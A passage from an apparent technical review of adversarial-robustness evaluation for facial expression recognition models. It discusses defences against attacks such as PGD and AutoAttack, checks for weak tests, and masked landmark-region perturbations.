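| Input quantization | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | Standard versions | No |
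| Attention-guided training in *SRED* | FGSM, BIM, PGD | Some perturbations came from similarly trained models | No such result reported |

A specially designed attack is less necessary for testing adversarial training than for testing other defences, because adversarial training adds no rounding step, random noise or second stage that an attack must get round. PGD with many steps and several random starts is therefore already a serious test. The gain reported for facial attention-aware training would be more convincing if it also held against AutoAttack, which combines several methods, so a single problem is less likely to make it fail.

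Some simple checks can reveal a weak test. An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as a black-box attack with the same budget, and accuracy should approach zero as the budget becomes very large, because the attacker could then replace the face. As expected, APGD reduced EmoDC's accuracy more than Square or Pixle did, although the three attacks had different limits. Dong and colleagues report only one APGD budget, so it isn't clear how fast EmoDC's accuracy falls as the budget grows.

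Tests with region-focused attacks would show whether a defence holds when an attacker changes fewer pixels by larger amounts. A defence that resists every whole-image attack at one ε also resists every masked attack at that ε, but an attacker who changes only the eyes, nose and mouth may accept a larger change to each pixel. With R at 60%, matching a whole-image attack of 8 steps per pixel takes about 13 steps inside the mask, and a network trained to resist changes of 8 steps is not guaranteed to resist changes of 13.

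An experimenter could test each defence with an attack adapted to it, at several perturbation budgets, both inside the landmark mask and across the whole image. Human viewers should also label the attacked faces, because the larger changes inside the mask are the most likely to alter the expression they see.
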